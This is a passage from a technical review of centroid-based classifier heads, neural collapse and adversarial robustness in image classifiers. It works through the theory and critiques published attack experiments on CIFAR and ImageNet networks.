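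The loss for an image of the tight class is lowest at (−4, 0), four units beyond the class centroid. Its lead there is 32, so the loss cannot fall below about 10⁻¹⁴. Pang and colleagues argue that training will tend to avoid this arrangement because the loss cannot reach zero, but the argument is weak for well-separated classes because their minimum loss is so close to zero.

The density they derive is inversely proportional to R^(d−1). Here too the appendix treats Δt as a thickness. The direct calculation gives

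N_yk·p(t)·(1 − e⁻ᵗ) / R^(d−2)

where N_yk counts the images of class y whose strongest rival is k, and p(t) now describes their losses. For small losses the new factor is close to t, so the correction strengthens the claim that low-loss regions are sparse. As before, the outcome also depends on p(t).

The theorem applies to fewer losses than the name "generalized softmax cross-entropy" suggests. It requires s_y ≠ s_k, which excludes the ordinary softmax head and the Max-Mahalanobis discriminant analysis loss. Their contours are parallel hyperplanes, so the region between two contours has infinite volume and the density as defined is meaningless. Pang and colleagues say only that such losses give the density no explicit supervision. Unequal spreads do occur in the 2018 Gaussian mixture loss, but the analysis covers only its classification term, not the likelihood term that pulls features toward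 their centroids.

Pang and colleagues also note that MMC's density is proportional to N_y, while the softmax density is proportional to the much smaller N_yk. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, so each pair of a class and a rival has fewer than two images on average. However, the derivation divides N_yk by the volume of the entire shell, even though the images it counts occupy only the part where k is the strongest rival. The comparison therefore exaggerates how sparse softmax features are.

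The point about direction from the earlier three-class example still holds. Softmax-type losses can decrease when features move away from their centroid, but the MMC loss cannot.

### The shape of the boundaries

The decision boundary between two classes is where their logits are equal, which is the contour with t = log 2 in the calculation above. In the example, it is a circle of radius 5.66 around (−4, 0). It crosses the segment between the centroids 1.66 units from the tight class's centroid and 2.34 units from the wide class's. Everything outside the circle belongs to the wide class, including points on the far side of the tight class, so an attacker can move features into the wide class by pushing them far enough in any direction.

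If two classes share a covariance Σ, the quadratic terms cancel, as shown earlier, and the boundary is the hyperplane

(μ_i − μ_j)ᵀΣ⁻¹z = constant

The decision boundary between two equally common classes passes through the midpoint between their centroids. It is perpendicular to the line joining them if Σ is a multiple of the identity, and generally tilted otherwise. Unequal class frequencies shift the boundary without changing its orientation. With identity covariance and centroids a distance D apart, the shift is log(π_i/π_j)/D, which is only 0.11 in the earlier example where one class is five times as common as the other.

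If the covariances Σ_i and Σ_j differ, the term ½zᵀ(Σ_j⁻¹ − Σ_i⁻¹)z remains and the boundary is a quadric, the higher-dimensional analogue of an ellipse, parabola or hyperbola. The matrix Σ_j⁻¹ − Σ_i⁻¹ determines its type. If class i is tighter in every direction, the boundary is an ellipsoid enclosing the region of class i. If class i is tighter in some directions and wider in others, the boundary is typically a hyperboloid. Directions in which the two classes have equal spread add no curvature, so the surface can also be a cylinder or a paraboloid. The 2018 Gaussian mixture head uses diagonal covariances, so the axes of its quadrics are parallel to the feature coordinate axes. Its 2020 revision fixes the covariances to the identity, which makes the boundaries flat again.

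### Why the simplex is optimal

With flat boundaries and a shared identity covariance, the distance from a centroid to the nearest boundary is half the distance to the nearest other centroid. The best arrangement therefore maximizes the smallest distance between any two centroids, given a limit on centroid length. Pang and colleagues proved in 2018 that the simplex arrangement does this.

The proof relies on the fact that a minimum cannot exceed an average. Let each of the M centroids have squared length at most C. The average squared distance over all pairs is

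[2M·Σ‖μ_i‖² − 2‖Σμ_i‖²] / [M(M − 1)]

The first sum is at most MC and the second term can only reduce the total, so the average is at most 2MC/(M − 1). The smallest distance is therefore at most

√(2MC/(M − 1))

To reach this limit, the centroids must be equally far apart, have squared length C, and sum to zero. The dot product of any two different centroids is then −C/(M − 1), so the centroids form a regular simplex. Pang and colleagues assume that the centroids sum to zero, but the inequality holds without this assumption.

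For ten classes and centroids of length 10, this gives a distance of 14.9 between centroids. Ten mutually perpendicular centroids of the same length would be 14.1 apart, so the simplex increases the distance by about 5%. With 100 classes the increase is only 0.5%, so the exact arrangement matters most when there are few classes. An encoder whose last step sets negative values to zero cannot produce a simplex of three or more centroids, because the simplex requires negative dot products and vectors without negative coordinates never have them.

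To connect the arrangement to robustness, Pang and colleagues assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian with unit variance. The signed distance from a random feature vector to the boundary with another class is then Gaussian too, with mean D/2 and variance 1. The expected absolute distance is

√(2/π)·exp(−D²/8) + (D/2)·[1 − 2Φ(−D/2)]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This increases with D and is practically equal to D/2 once D exceeds 10. They define the robustness of the classifier as the smallest such value over all pairs of classes, so the simplex maximizes it.

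This is a weak definition of robustness. Taking the absolute value gives misclassified points a positive distance, so two identical classes would score 0.80. The definition also averages over all the images of a class, while an attacker needs only those near a boundary. Finally, it measures distance in feature space rather than input space.

### A loss that finds the simplex by itself

Wan and colleagues argue that the 2020 version of the Gaussian mixture loss, which learns its centroids, is still minimized by a symmetric arrangement of them. They assume that classes are equally common and that each class's features follow a Gaussian with identity covariance around its learned centroid. The expected penalty is then a constant plus λ/M² times the sum of the squared distances between centroids over ordered pairs.

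The expected classification term has no closed form. It equals log M minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Gaussian of a class to the mixture of all classes. Wan and colleagues replace this divergence with a known approximation, which turns the classification term into

(1/M) Σ_n log Σ_m exp(−½‖μ_n − μ_m‖²)

The function exp(−x/2) is convex. By Jensen's inequality, for a given average squared distance from centroid n to the others, the inner sum is smallest when all those distances are equal. A second use of the inequality shows that the common distance should be the same for every class. Writing the common distance as δ and leaving out a constant, the loss is then

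log(1 + (M − 1)·exp(−δ²/2)) + λδ²(M − 1)/M

The first term pushes centroids apart and the second pulls them together. Setting the derivative to zero gives

exp(−δ²/2) = 2λ / [M − 2λ(M − 1)]

Wan and colleagues used a weight of λ = 0.1 for image classification, which gives a δ of about 2.7 with ten classes. At λ = 0.5 or more, the centroids collapse to a single point.

A distance of 2.7 puts the boundary only about 1.4 standard deviations from each centroid, so the assumed Gaussians overlap heavily. A real encoder can reduce the overlap by making its features more compact than the assumption allows, but then the derivation no longer applies. Wan and colleagues cite the 2018 theorem to argue that a symmetric arrangement is robust. That theorem compares arrangements whose centroids have the same maximum length, whereas here λ sets the length, so the distances between centroids can be equal but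 small.

Softmax heads trained long enough on balanced data also tend toward a simplex, an effect known as neural collapse.

### Softmax as nearest-centroid assignment

Completing the square turns each linear score into a squared distance plus an offset that varies by class. *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* (Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu, 2020) removes the offsets. K-means clustering alternates between assigning each point to its nearest center and moving each center to the average of its points.

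Take a softmax head without biases and add the same vector v to every weight vector W_k. Every score rises by v·z, so the probabilities do not change. If v gives all the vectors Z_k = W_k + v the same length, then

‖z − Z_k‖² = ‖z‖² − 2z·Z_k + constant

and the class with the highest score is the one with the nearest Z_k. Suppose W_1 = (3, 0) and W_2 = (0, 1). Adding v = (−1, 1) gives Z_1 = (2, 1) and Z_2 = (−1, 2), both of length √5. The feature vector (1, 2) has linear scores 3 and 2, and squared distances 2 and 4, so class 1 wins either way.

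Hess and colleagues state that a suitable v exists whenever the number of features is at least M − 1. The weight vectors must also be non-degenerate. For example, if three of them lie on one line, no shift can give them equal length. The equivalence covers only the assignment step of k-means, because softmax training does not require Z_k to be the average of its class.

Because the Z_k have equal length, each class occupies a cone with its tip at the origin. The softmax prediction depends only on which cone contains z, so features can lie far from Z_k and still receive high confidence. Hess and colleagues argue that this makes the classifier fragile. If an altered image x̃ moves from class k to class l and the encoder has Lipschitz constant K, two uses of the triangle inequality show that the change to the image has length at least

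[‖Z_l − Z_k‖ − ‖z(x̃) − Z_l‖ − ‖z(x) − Z_k‖] / K

They read three causes of fragility off this bound: a large K, centroids close together, and features far from their centroids.

The third is hard to apply to a softmax head because its centroids are not unique. In the example, v = (0, 4) works as well as (−1, 1) and gives centroids (3, 4) and (0, 5). This changes the distance from a feature vector to its centroid without changing the network or the distance between the two centroids. Centroids of equal length are further apart in a simplex than at right angles, although Hess and colleagues state that they are furthest apart when perpendicular. With two classes, for example, centroids of length 1 are 1.41 apart at right angles and 2 apart in opposite directions.

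Their remedy, the Gauss network, uses the average feature vector c_k of each class as its centroid and computes the confidence for that class as exp(−‖z − c_k‖²). These values need not add up to one, so an image far from every centroid gets a confidence near zero for all classes. Hess and colleagues fine-tuned trained networks to pull features toward the class averages, then ran a one-pixel attack on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The attack fooled the ordinary networks on 33% to 52% of the images and the Gauss networks on 5% to 18%. Accuracy on clean images changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Robustness to a one-pixel attack is weak evidence of robustness to attacks that can change every pixel slightly, and their only gradient attack was single-step FGSM on MNIST.

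### The sample-complexity argument

High density helps a defender only if it leads to robust learning. For this link, Pang and colleagues rely on *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018).

Schmidt and colleagues study two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. An input x has P values and follows a Gaussian with mean yθ and standard deviation σ in each value. The vector θ has length √P, so a typical entry has size 1, while σ can be as large as a constant times P^(1/4). The noise in each value can therefore be much larger than the signal, but the signal adds up over all P values, so one labeled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. The classifier uses w = y·x from that example as its weight vector and predicts the sign of w·x′ for a new input x′.

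An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. After one example, the weights are mostly noise of size σ, so this sum is of order P^(5/4), while the score is of order P. The attack therefore succeeds when ε is well above P^(−1/4). Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for ε in this range, up to 1/4, a number of examples proportional to ε²√P is enough for at most 1% robust error. They also prove that with fewer than a constant times ε²√P/log P examples, any learning algorithm has a robust error close to one half, no better than always predicting the same class.

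A similar gap appeared on real images. An adversarially trained network classified all of the attacked CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 47% of the attacked test images.

The theorem does not support Pang and colleagues' inference from crowded features to robust learning. It concerns the number of independent examples, which crowding does not increase. It also assumes that inputs come from a fixed distribution, whereas the encoder learns its features from the same images whose density the argument measures, and the features of test images may be more scattered. Applying the theorem to features would also require replacing ε with the largest shift an attacker can cause in the features. Making a class more compact lowers σ, but the size of this shift depends on the encoder.

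The paper's second model comes closer to supporting the use of a learned encoder. Each input value is either +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for ordinary learning. A classifier that first replaces every value with its sign needs no extra examples, because an attack with ε below 1 cannot flip any sign. The right transformation can therefore remove the gap. This benefit comes from how the encoder responds to small changes in the input, not from how densely it packs the classes.

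### From features to images

Pang et al. (2018) state that the best robustness in feature space "further results in better robustness in the input space", but they do not prove it.

With ten classes and centroids of length 10, the boundary is 7.45 from each centroid. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a change of ℓ2 length 1.74. Even if the image's features start exactly on their centroid, the attacker reaches the boundary if the encoder stretches that change about 4.3 times (7.45/1.74) in the direction of another centroid.

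If the encoder is roughly linear near the image, Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear scores applies, and crossing the threshold requires an average gradient of 7.45/(3072 × 8/255), or 0.077, per pixel value. At that gradient, changing one pixel value from 0 to 1 would move the features toward the other centroid by only 0.08 units.

Longer centroids do not improve robustness by themselves, because scaling up the features raises the margin and the stretch together. Only the ratio of margin to stretch can be compared with a pixel budget.

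Serban, Poll and Visser (2021) skip this conversion in *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness*. They push centroids apart by gradient descent before training and expect resilience to larger attacks because the distance between centroids exceeds ε, but that distance is in feature units and ε is in pixel values. Their objective also rewards distance without limiting the length of the centroids, so the separation depends on how long the optimization runs.

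The geometry does not rule out a robust encoder. Two images of different classes whose pixel values differ by 0.25 (root mean square) are 13.9 apart. Mapping them to centroids 14.9 apart takes an average stretch of 1.1 along the line between them, well below 4.3. However, the MMC loss on a training image depends on where the encoder sends that image, not on how the features change around it. An encoder could send every training image to its centroid, with zero loss and perfect compactness, and still have a steep slope at each image.

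To limit the stretch directly, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) proposes keeping the encoder's Lipschitz constant near 1 while maximizing the average margin in feature space, so that the feature margin becomes a lower bound on the image margin. The scale of the centroids then matters again, because an encoder with Lipschitz constant 1 cannot send two images 13.9 apart to centroids 14.9 apart.

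*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) instead models the attack as a displacement of the feature vector. Conclusions from this model apply to a real attack only to the extent that the modeled displacement matches what pixel changes can cause.

A Lipschitz constant is also a worst case over all images and directions. Two images with the same feature margin can differ widely in how much their pixels must change to change the predicted class, because the encoder may be steep near one and flat near the other. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a network "margin consistent" if its feature margin tracks the image margin, and notes that Lipschitz continuity of the encoder does not guarantee this. The paper reports correlations of up to 0.86 between the logit margin and the image margin among robust classifiers.

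Training on attacked images constrains the slope more directly. Pang and colleagues observe that if an image x and its attacked version x′ both enter the MMC loss, then

‖z(x) − μ_y‖² + ‖z(x′) − μ_y‖² ≥ ½‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

If the two losses add up to 1, the attack has moved the features by at most 2 units. This limit holds only for the altered images used in training, so a stronger attack could move the features further.

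## Measurements of features in trained networks

### Two-dimensional plots

To see how different losses affect features, Wan and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with six convolutional layers followed by a layer with only two outputs, and plotted each training image as a point. They compared the softmax loss, center loss, a large-margin variant of softmax and their 2018 Gaussian mixture loss. Judging by eye, they found that only the Gaussian mixture loss produced features that roughly followed one Gaussian per class. Raising its margin parameter α from 0 to 1 widened the gaps between classes. Pang and colleagues cite these plots as consistent with their analysis of softmax-type losses, in which features with a low loss spread out over the space.

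Pang and colleagues made a similar plot for the MMC loss, using all 10,000 MNIST test images, whose features form ten clusters. For two images, they also drew the path of the features during a 50-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.3. The attack progressed much faster with distances to the centroids as its objective than with cross-entropy, so testing this network with a standard cross-entropy attack would have overstated its robustness.

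The plot shows the head's entire input, which is two features per image. Plotting 64 features would require a projection, which can make distant points overlap. With two features, a reader can see whether clusters are round, whether they drift outward and where an attack moves an image.

But restricting features to two dimensions distorts the arrangement of the classes. A simplex of ten centroids needs nine dimensions, and a plane can hold only three equidistant points. Ten centroids of length 10 spaced evenly around a circle are 6.2 units from their nearest neighbors, compared with 14.9 in a simplex. On the circle, each class shares a boundary with only two others, while in a simplex it borders all nine.

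The narrow layer also lowers accuracy. When Wan and colleagues widened it from two features to 100, the test error fell from 1.82% to 0.68% with softmax and from 1.17% to 0.39% with the Gaussian mixture loss at α = 1. A plot of clean images also doesn't show how sharply the encoder's features change when the image changes.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, computed statistics on full-size feature vectors instead. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven datasets ranging from MNIST to ImageNet, using an ordinary softmax head and cross-entropy loss. For each of the 21 combinations, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates, 480 training runs in all, and kept the network with the best final test error.

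Training lasted 300 or 350 epochs, well past the point where the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. Papyan and colleagues call the period after that point the terminal phase of training. In their definition, it starts at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because mislabeled images can keep a network from reaching 100%. The loss is still above zero at that point, so gradient descent keeps changing the features.

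To describe where the features end up, let μ_k be the average feature vector of class k over the training images, μ̄ the average of all these class means, and m_k = μ_k − μ̄ the centered mean. Neural collapse consists of four properties:

1. The features of each class contract to their class mean. The measure is tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/M, where Σ_W is the average covariance of features around their own class mean, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_B only in the directions where the class means differ.
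2. The centered means approach a simplex arrangement. Two measures track this: the standard deviation of the lengths ‖m_k‖ divided by their average, and the average of |cos(m_j, m_k) + 1/(M − 1)| over all pairs of classes.
3. The weight vectors of the softmax head become proportional to the centered means. The measure is the squared distance between the matrix of all weights and the matrix of all centered means, after scaling both to length 1.
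4. The head comes to pick the class with the nearest mean. The measure is the share of test images on which the softmax head and the nearest-mean rule disagree.

All these quantities fell toward zero during training, and the features kept contracting well into the terminal phase. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), a paper on removing hidden triggers from networks, reports that collapse is a matter of degree and begins before the terminal phase.

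The first measure does not depend on the scale of the features. For ten classes with simplex centroids of length 10 and a variance of 1 in every direction within each class, Σ_B has nine equal eigenvalues of 100/9, and the measure is 0.081. Making the clusters ten times narrower reduces it to 0.00081, but multiplying all features by ten leaves it unchanged. It therefore measures how compact the clusters are relative to their separation, which is what matters for a nearest-centroid rule.

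Subtracting μ̄ also allows collapse in encoders that never output negative values. Such an encoder cannot place three class means in a simplex centered at the origin, but it can place them at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), leaves three vectors of equal length with a cosine of −1/2 between each pair, as in a simplex.

Papyan and colleagues prove that the last two properties follow from the first two for certain optimal heads. One is the linear head that minimizes squared error on fixed features. Webb and Lowe showed in 1990 that its weights are the centered means multiplied by the inverse of the total covariance, up to a constant. Once the variation within classes is gone, the total covariance equals Σ_B. When the class means form a simplex, Σ_B is the same in every direction they span, so its inverse only rescales the centered means, and the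 weights are proportional to the m_k. Because all the m_k have the same length, the class with the largest score is the one with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues also prove the result for the maximum-margin head, which gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches when the features are fixed and linearly separable.

They also give a reason why a simplex is a good final arrangement for the class means. Suppose each feature vector is its class mean plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and no class mean is longer than 1. As σ shrinks, the error rate of a linear head falls roughly as exp(−β/σ²). The largest possible β is M/(4(M − 1)), and only a simplex reaches it. This β is one eighth of the squared distance between simplex centroids of length 1, so the result uses the same geometry as the Max-Mahalanobis centroids. The noise in this model is random and is added to the features, whereas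 an attacker chooses a change to the pixels.

### What collapse does for robustness

Long training with an ordinary softmax head thus produces much of the geometry that the new heads impose, including tightly clustered classes, evenly separated class means and a nearest-centroid rule. If that geometry made classifiers robust, fully trained softmax networks should be hard to attack.

Papyan and colleagues reported that robustness improves during the terminal phase of training. They ran DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps toward the closest boundary, on 100 test images for each combination of dataset and network. They divided the length of the change to each image by the length of the image. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 across the 21 combinations. The mean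 is about ten times the median, so a few combinations account for most of the gain. DeepFool does not necessarily find the smallest change that works, so a longer change can mean a less efficient attack. The rise also does not isolate the effect of collapse, because other things change late in training.

Accuracy on ordinary test images rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points over the terminal phase, but on ImageNet it fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images, and describes several settings in which stronger collapse on training images coincided with worse test performance.

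Attacks also succeed on training images, whose features do lie close to their class means. This makes it less convincing that softmax networks are fragile because their test features stay scattered, and that a centroid head would fix the problem by clustering those features too.

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a VGG and a ResNet-18 for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs of each, and confirmed that the training features collapsed. After they attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the networks misclassified every image they had previously classified correctly. The simplex also disappeared when the attacked images were grouped by their true class. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the simplex, although such noise has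 about the same ℓ2 length as the largest change the attack can make.

Su and colleagues grouped the attacked features by the class the network predicted for them and found that each group's mean pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of that class, a pattern they call "cluster leaping". For comparison, any two clean class means in a ten-class simplex are 96 degrees apart.

Su and colleagues also used a targeted attack that pushed images of each class toward the next class, and images of the last class toward the first, which kept the groups equal in size. The attack succeeded on every image. The mean features of the attacked groups were again separated by equal angles, as in a simplex, but their lengths differed on CIFAR-10 and the features within each group stayed spread out. The attack therefore reproduces the direction of the target class better than its exact position.

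A feature vector that moves from one class mean to another travels twice the distance to the boundary between them. The factor of two is only approximate here because the lengths vary, but it suggests that many of these attacks moved features much farther than necessary to cross the boundary. The mathematical analysis did not rule out an encoder that maps its training images close to their class means but is still steep around each image, and these softmax networks are an example.

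### Collapse in adversarially trained networks

Su and colleagues also trained networks on PGD examples until they classified every clean and attacked training image correctly. These networks collapsed too, with the class means of clean and attacked images each forming a simplex. The angle between matching means shrank toward zero, so the two simplexes coincided, although attacked images remained somewhat more spread out around their means than clean ones. On the training set, a nearest-mean rule was therefore robust to the attack that had made it fail in the ordinary networks.

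The test images, however, did not collapse in ordinary networks and were even further from collapse in the adversarially trained ones, whose accuracy on attacked test images was below 40%. This weakens the argument that crowding training images together gives each one enough neighbors for robust learning. Here even the attacked training images gathered around their class means, but most of the robustness did not carry over to new images.

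Robustness does not seem to require collapse either. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, minimizes

−log p_y(x) + β·KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̄))

where p(x) is the vector of predicted probabilities for the clean image, x̄ is its attacked version, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β was 6 in these experiments. The first term rewards accuracy on clean images, and the second penalizes any change in the prediction under attack. Both terms approached zero on the training images, yet the features formed no simplex, and the collapse measures stayed about ten times higher than under ordinary adversarial training. The same pattern held on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. TRADES was among the strongest defenses of its time, so Su and colleagues conclude that a robust classifier can do without collapse.

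In the early layers of ordinary networks, attacked images clustered as tightly as clean ones, and a difference appeared only in later layers. A nearest-mean rule built on early-layer features still classified about 40% of the attacked images correctly, for both training and test images. The attack targeted the output of the whole network, and an attacker who knew about the early-layer rule would target that instead, so the 40% is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense. The later layers evidently amplify a disturbance that is still small in the earlier ones. The classes also become compact mostly in those later layers.

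### Gaussian heads on CLIP and ImageBind features

Some encoders group images by class before anyone trains a head for them. CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions to place an image's features close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. ImageBind extends this contrastive training to other kinds of data, such as audio and depth maps. Chopin and Dahyot (2024), in *Performance of Gaussian Mixture Model Classifiers on Embedded Feature Spaces*, froze both encoders and trained only Gaussian mixture heads on their features, which number 768 per image for CLIP and 1,024 for ImageBind.

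Their own head gives each Gaussian a spherical covariance, which takes a single number. They compared it with an earlier head by Hayashi and Uchida that allows diagonal or full covariances. A full covariance matrix for 1,024 features has about 525,000 free entries, and the full version did not fit on their machine for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With one Gaussian per class, the accuracies in percent were:

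| Encoder and dataset | Spherical | Diagonal | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 88.7 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 72.1 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 71.6 | 80.1 | not run |
| ImageBind, CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| ImageBind, CIFAR-100 | 91.2 | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| ImageBind, ImageNet | 84.1 | 59.8 | not run |

One Gaussian per class was often sufficient. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy with two Gaussians per class was 98.8%, only 0.1 points higher than the spherical head with one, and that model also used a learned linear layer before the head. Chopin and Dahyot hypothesize that contrastive training concentrates the features of each class, but they measure only accuracy, not how compact the features are.

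A diagonal covariance can always take spherical values, so the diagonal head could in principle represent the solution that scored 84.1% on ImageNet. The diagonal head reached only 59.8%, so some of the gap comes from how the heads were trained or from overfitting. The table is therefore weak evidence that classes are round in ImageBind and elongated in CLIP.

Chopin and Dahyot measured accuracy on unaltered images and ran no adversarial attacks. Because they froze the encoders, a given change to an image moves its features by the same amount whichever head is used.

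## The designers' own attack experiments

The mathematics and the feature measurements don't establish how far an attacker can move an image's features in a trained network, so the new heads' designers attacked their own networks. Most reported large robustness gains over softmax without adversarial training, but later tests with stronger attacks revised the best-known figures downward. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for networks trained without attacked images.

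### Adapting PGD to a distance loss

Pang and colleagues, who ran the most detailed tests, trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with each of several losses, including the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss with centroids of length 10. Because large logits can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, they attacked the MMC networks using the distance between features and centroids instead. Their untargeted PGD maximizes ½‖z − μ_y‖², which pushes the features z away from the correct centroid μ_y. Their targeted version minimizes ½‖z − μ_t‖², which pulls z toward the centroid μ_t of a chosen wrong class t.

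Each step changed a pixel value by up to 2/255. The designers ran every attack several times from different random starts. Attacks of 100 and 200 steps gave about the same accuracy as attacks of 50 steps. The table gives the percentage of test images each network still classified correctly at a budget of 8/255.

| Training loss | Clean images | Untargeted, 10 steps | Untargeted, 50 steps | Targeted, 50 steps |
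|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 92.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 | ≤ 1 |
| Center loss | 92.8 | 4.4 | 4.3 | ≤ 1 |
| Max-Mahalanobis discriminant analysis | 92.4 | 16.5 | 9.7 | ≤ 1 |
| Gaussian mixture (2018) | 92.5 | 19.8 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| MMC, random centroids | 92.3 | 29.2 | 18.4 | 20.9 |
| MMC, simplex centroids | 92.7 | 36.0 | 24.8 | 26.6 |

MMC classified 24.8% of images correctly under the 50-step untargeted attack, against 3.6% for softmax, and lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy. Increasing the attack from 10 to 50 steps lowered MMC's accuracy by 11 points and removed three quarters of the apparent robustness of the Gaussian mixture loss. That loss did barely better than softmax in the untargeted test, although Wan and colleagues had mainly proposed using its likelihoods to detect attacked images, not to classify them correctly.

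### Why the untargeted attack was too weak

In the table, the targeted attack is often more successful than the untargeted one. An untargeted attack should be at least as successful, since any wrong class counts. The discriminant analysis network classified 9.7% of images correctly under the untargeted attack and at most 1% under the targeted one. At a budget of 16/255, the MMC network classified 17.5% correctly under the untargeted attack and 13.4% under the targeted one. The untargeted attack therefore missed adversarial examples that the targeted attack found.

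For MMC, the reason may lie in the objective. Suppose the centroids are (2, 0), (−1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73), as in the earlier example, and an image of class 1 has features at (2, 0). Moving the features outward to (6, 0) raises the MMC loss from 0 to 8, but the image is still nearest to its own centroid. Moving them just over 1.73 units toward (−1, 1.73) changes the predicted class, with a loss of only about 1.5. An attack that maximizes distance from the correct centroid can therefore use up its perturbation budget moving the features in a direction that doesn't change the predicted class.

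Pang and colleagues also had a better attack objective, the squared distance to the nearest wrong centroid minus the squared distance to the correct one. Minimizing it moves the features toward a decision boundary, and their appendix calls it the optimal choice for causing a wrong prediction. They used it in the C&W attack but kept the simpler objective for PGD and SPSA.

The designers' own results already support a lower figure for MMC's robust accuracy. If an image counts as robust only when it withstands both attack modes, that accuracy is at most 24.8% at 8/255 and 13.4% at 16/255. The true figures could be well below these, because the two attacks may succeed on different images.

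### The random-centroid ablation

MMC differs from softmax in that it penalizes the distance to a fixed centroid and arranges the centroids in a simplex. To separate the effects of these two changes, Pang and colleagues trained a second MMC network with centroids drawn at random from a sphere of radius 10. They kept the loss, the architecture and the length of the centroids the same.

This network still classified 18.4% of images correctly under the 50-step untargeted attack, so the simplex arrangement added 6.4 points. The discriminant analysis network, which uses the simplex but trains with a softmax, classified 9.7% correctly under the untargeted attack and almost none under the targeted one. Most of the measured gain therefore came from replacing the softmax with a direct penalty on distance. Pang and colleagues conclude that high sample density alone makes a network much more robust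 than the other losses do, and that the optimal centroids improve robustness further.

One limitation of this conclusion is that random centroids are already well separated in high dimensions, where random directions tend to be nearly perpendicular. With ten centroids of length 10 in 64 dimensions, the average pair is about 14 units apart and the closest pair typically about 12, compared with 14.9 in a simplex. The ablation thus compares good separation with slightly better separation and provides little evidence about the effect of placing centroids close together.

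Changing the loss affects the gradients that an attacker can follow as well as compactness, so the same ablation would show a gain even if the new loss merely made the network harder to attack with PGD.

### Smallest changes and gradient-free attacks

Pang and colleagues also tested C&W (nine binary search steps of 1,000 iterations each), SPSA at 8/255, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the table, the C&W columns give the average ℓ2 norm of the changes to CIFAR-10 images, and the last two columns give accuracy in percent.

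| Training loss | C&W, targeted | C&W, untargeted | SPSA, untargeted | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.2 | 52.0 |
| Center loss | 0.13 | 0.07 | 6.0 | 55.4 |
| Max-Mahalanobis discriminant analysis | 0.17 | 0.10 | 13.2 | 57.9 |
| Gaussian mixture (2018) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 45.9 | 59.2 |
| MMC | 0.34 | 0.17 | 56.9 | 69.3 |

MMC more than doubled the change an attacker needs, as measured by the C&W attack, but that change was still tiny. An ℓ2 length of 0.17, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, is less than 1/255 per value. The random noise was about 16 times as long, and the network still classified 69% of the noisy images correctly.

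These distances also cast doubt on the PGD result. Suppose C&W succeeded on every image. Even if the three quarters of images that PGD defeated needed no change, the remaining quarter would need an average change of only about 0.69, or 3/255 per value when spread evenly. C&W can concentrate its changes in a few pixels, so some of these images may not have adversarial examples within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but PGD probably missed some that do.

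The check for gradient masking used SPSA, an attack whose strength depends on its batch size, the number of gradient estimates it averages before each step. At the usual batch size of 128, MMC still classified 57% of images correctly. That fell to 41% at 4,096 and 37% at 8,192. The figures for targeted SPSA were 69%, 52% and 49%.

The results for the largest batch are close to those of 10-step PGD, which left accuracy at 36.0% untargeted and 48.7% targeted. Pang and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that the robustness was real. It does suggest that PGD was getting usable gradients of its objective. However, SPSA used the same objective, so both attacks would fail if optimizing it did not lead to misclassification. 50-step PGD had already reduced the accuracy to 24.8%, which shows that ten steps were too few.

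SPSA with a small batch can overstate a network's robustness. The network trained with the Gaussian mixture loss classified 45.9% of images correctly under SPSA with 128 estimates, but 4.9% under PGD.

### More classes and deeper networks

On CIFAR-100, the MMC network had a clean accuracy of 71.9%, one percentage point below softmax. Under 10-step untargeted PGD at 8/255, it classified 23.4% of images correctly, compared with 8.0% for softmax and 15.3% for the Gaussian mixture loss. The average change made by the untargeted C&W attack was 0.085 for MMC and 0.047 for softmax. The MMC figure was roughly half that on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues explain that having 100 classes makes it easier for an attack to reach some wrong class but harder to reach a particular one.

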